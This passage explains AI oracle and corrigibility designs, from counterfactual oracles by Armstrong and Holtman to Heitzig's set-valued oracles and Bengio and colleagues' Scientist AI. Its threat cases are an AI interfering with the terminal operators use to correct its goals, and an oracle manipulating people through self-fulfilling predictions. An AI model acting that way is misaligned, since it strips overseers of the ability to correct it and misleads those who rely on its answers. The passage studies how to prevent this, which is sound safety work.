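It also removes the evidence of how people react to a blank screen. Armstrong's oracle learns from real erasures, but Holtman's has none to learn from. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that would give them no more information about the current question than a blank screen would. This could be useful because nothing has gone wrong for these people. A model built from their behaviour would contain neither panic nor a second attempt. It would be less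 accurate about people facing a blank screen, but closer to the world that the designers want the oracle to describe.

Holtman studied another design, an AI whose operators can correct its goals through an input terminal. To stop the AI from interfering with the terminal, he had it plan for an imagined world where the terminal has no effect. In some of his simulations, the people in that world found that they could not correct the AI and physically attacked it. The AI's plans for dealing with the attack then affected what it did in the real world. These simulated people behaved like Christiano's panicking operators, but the simulation shows only what can follow from assumptions about people, not what real people would do.

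### Doing without the rare event

Recent work on oracles has moved away from hiding answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still proposes that people ask some questions as if the answer would be deleted immediately. They would put these questions to Scientist AI, a proposed system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. The paper warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the system's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid, which is an extreme form of Christiano's worry about strange beliefs.

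Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects more basically that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a prediction that assumes they will not read it "describes the wrong world". In the profit example, the intended answer of 6 becomes wrong as soon as staff publish it. He proposes that the oracle give a range instead. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from what would happen with no answer to the self-fulfilling value that repeated questions would reach. In the example, that would be 6 to 10.5. Staff who kept asking would learn nothing new, because the range already includes every answer they could get.

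Training gives the current version of Scientist AI no incentive to manipulate people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train the system on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after people read its answers. It can predict the effects of publishing an answer, but it isn't trained to prefer any of them. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate software chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system, provided that dangerous systems are rare to begin with and training does not happen to favour them.

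This design does not depend on how people would behave after a near-impossible event. It does require developers to keep the results of published answers out of the current round of training, even when those results would make the system more accurate. Developers may record them only as ordinary observations for a later round. Following this rule also takes discipline, and a competitive company might be tempted to break it. But developers would apply the rule in every round, and an outsider could check the training data to see whether they had followed it.
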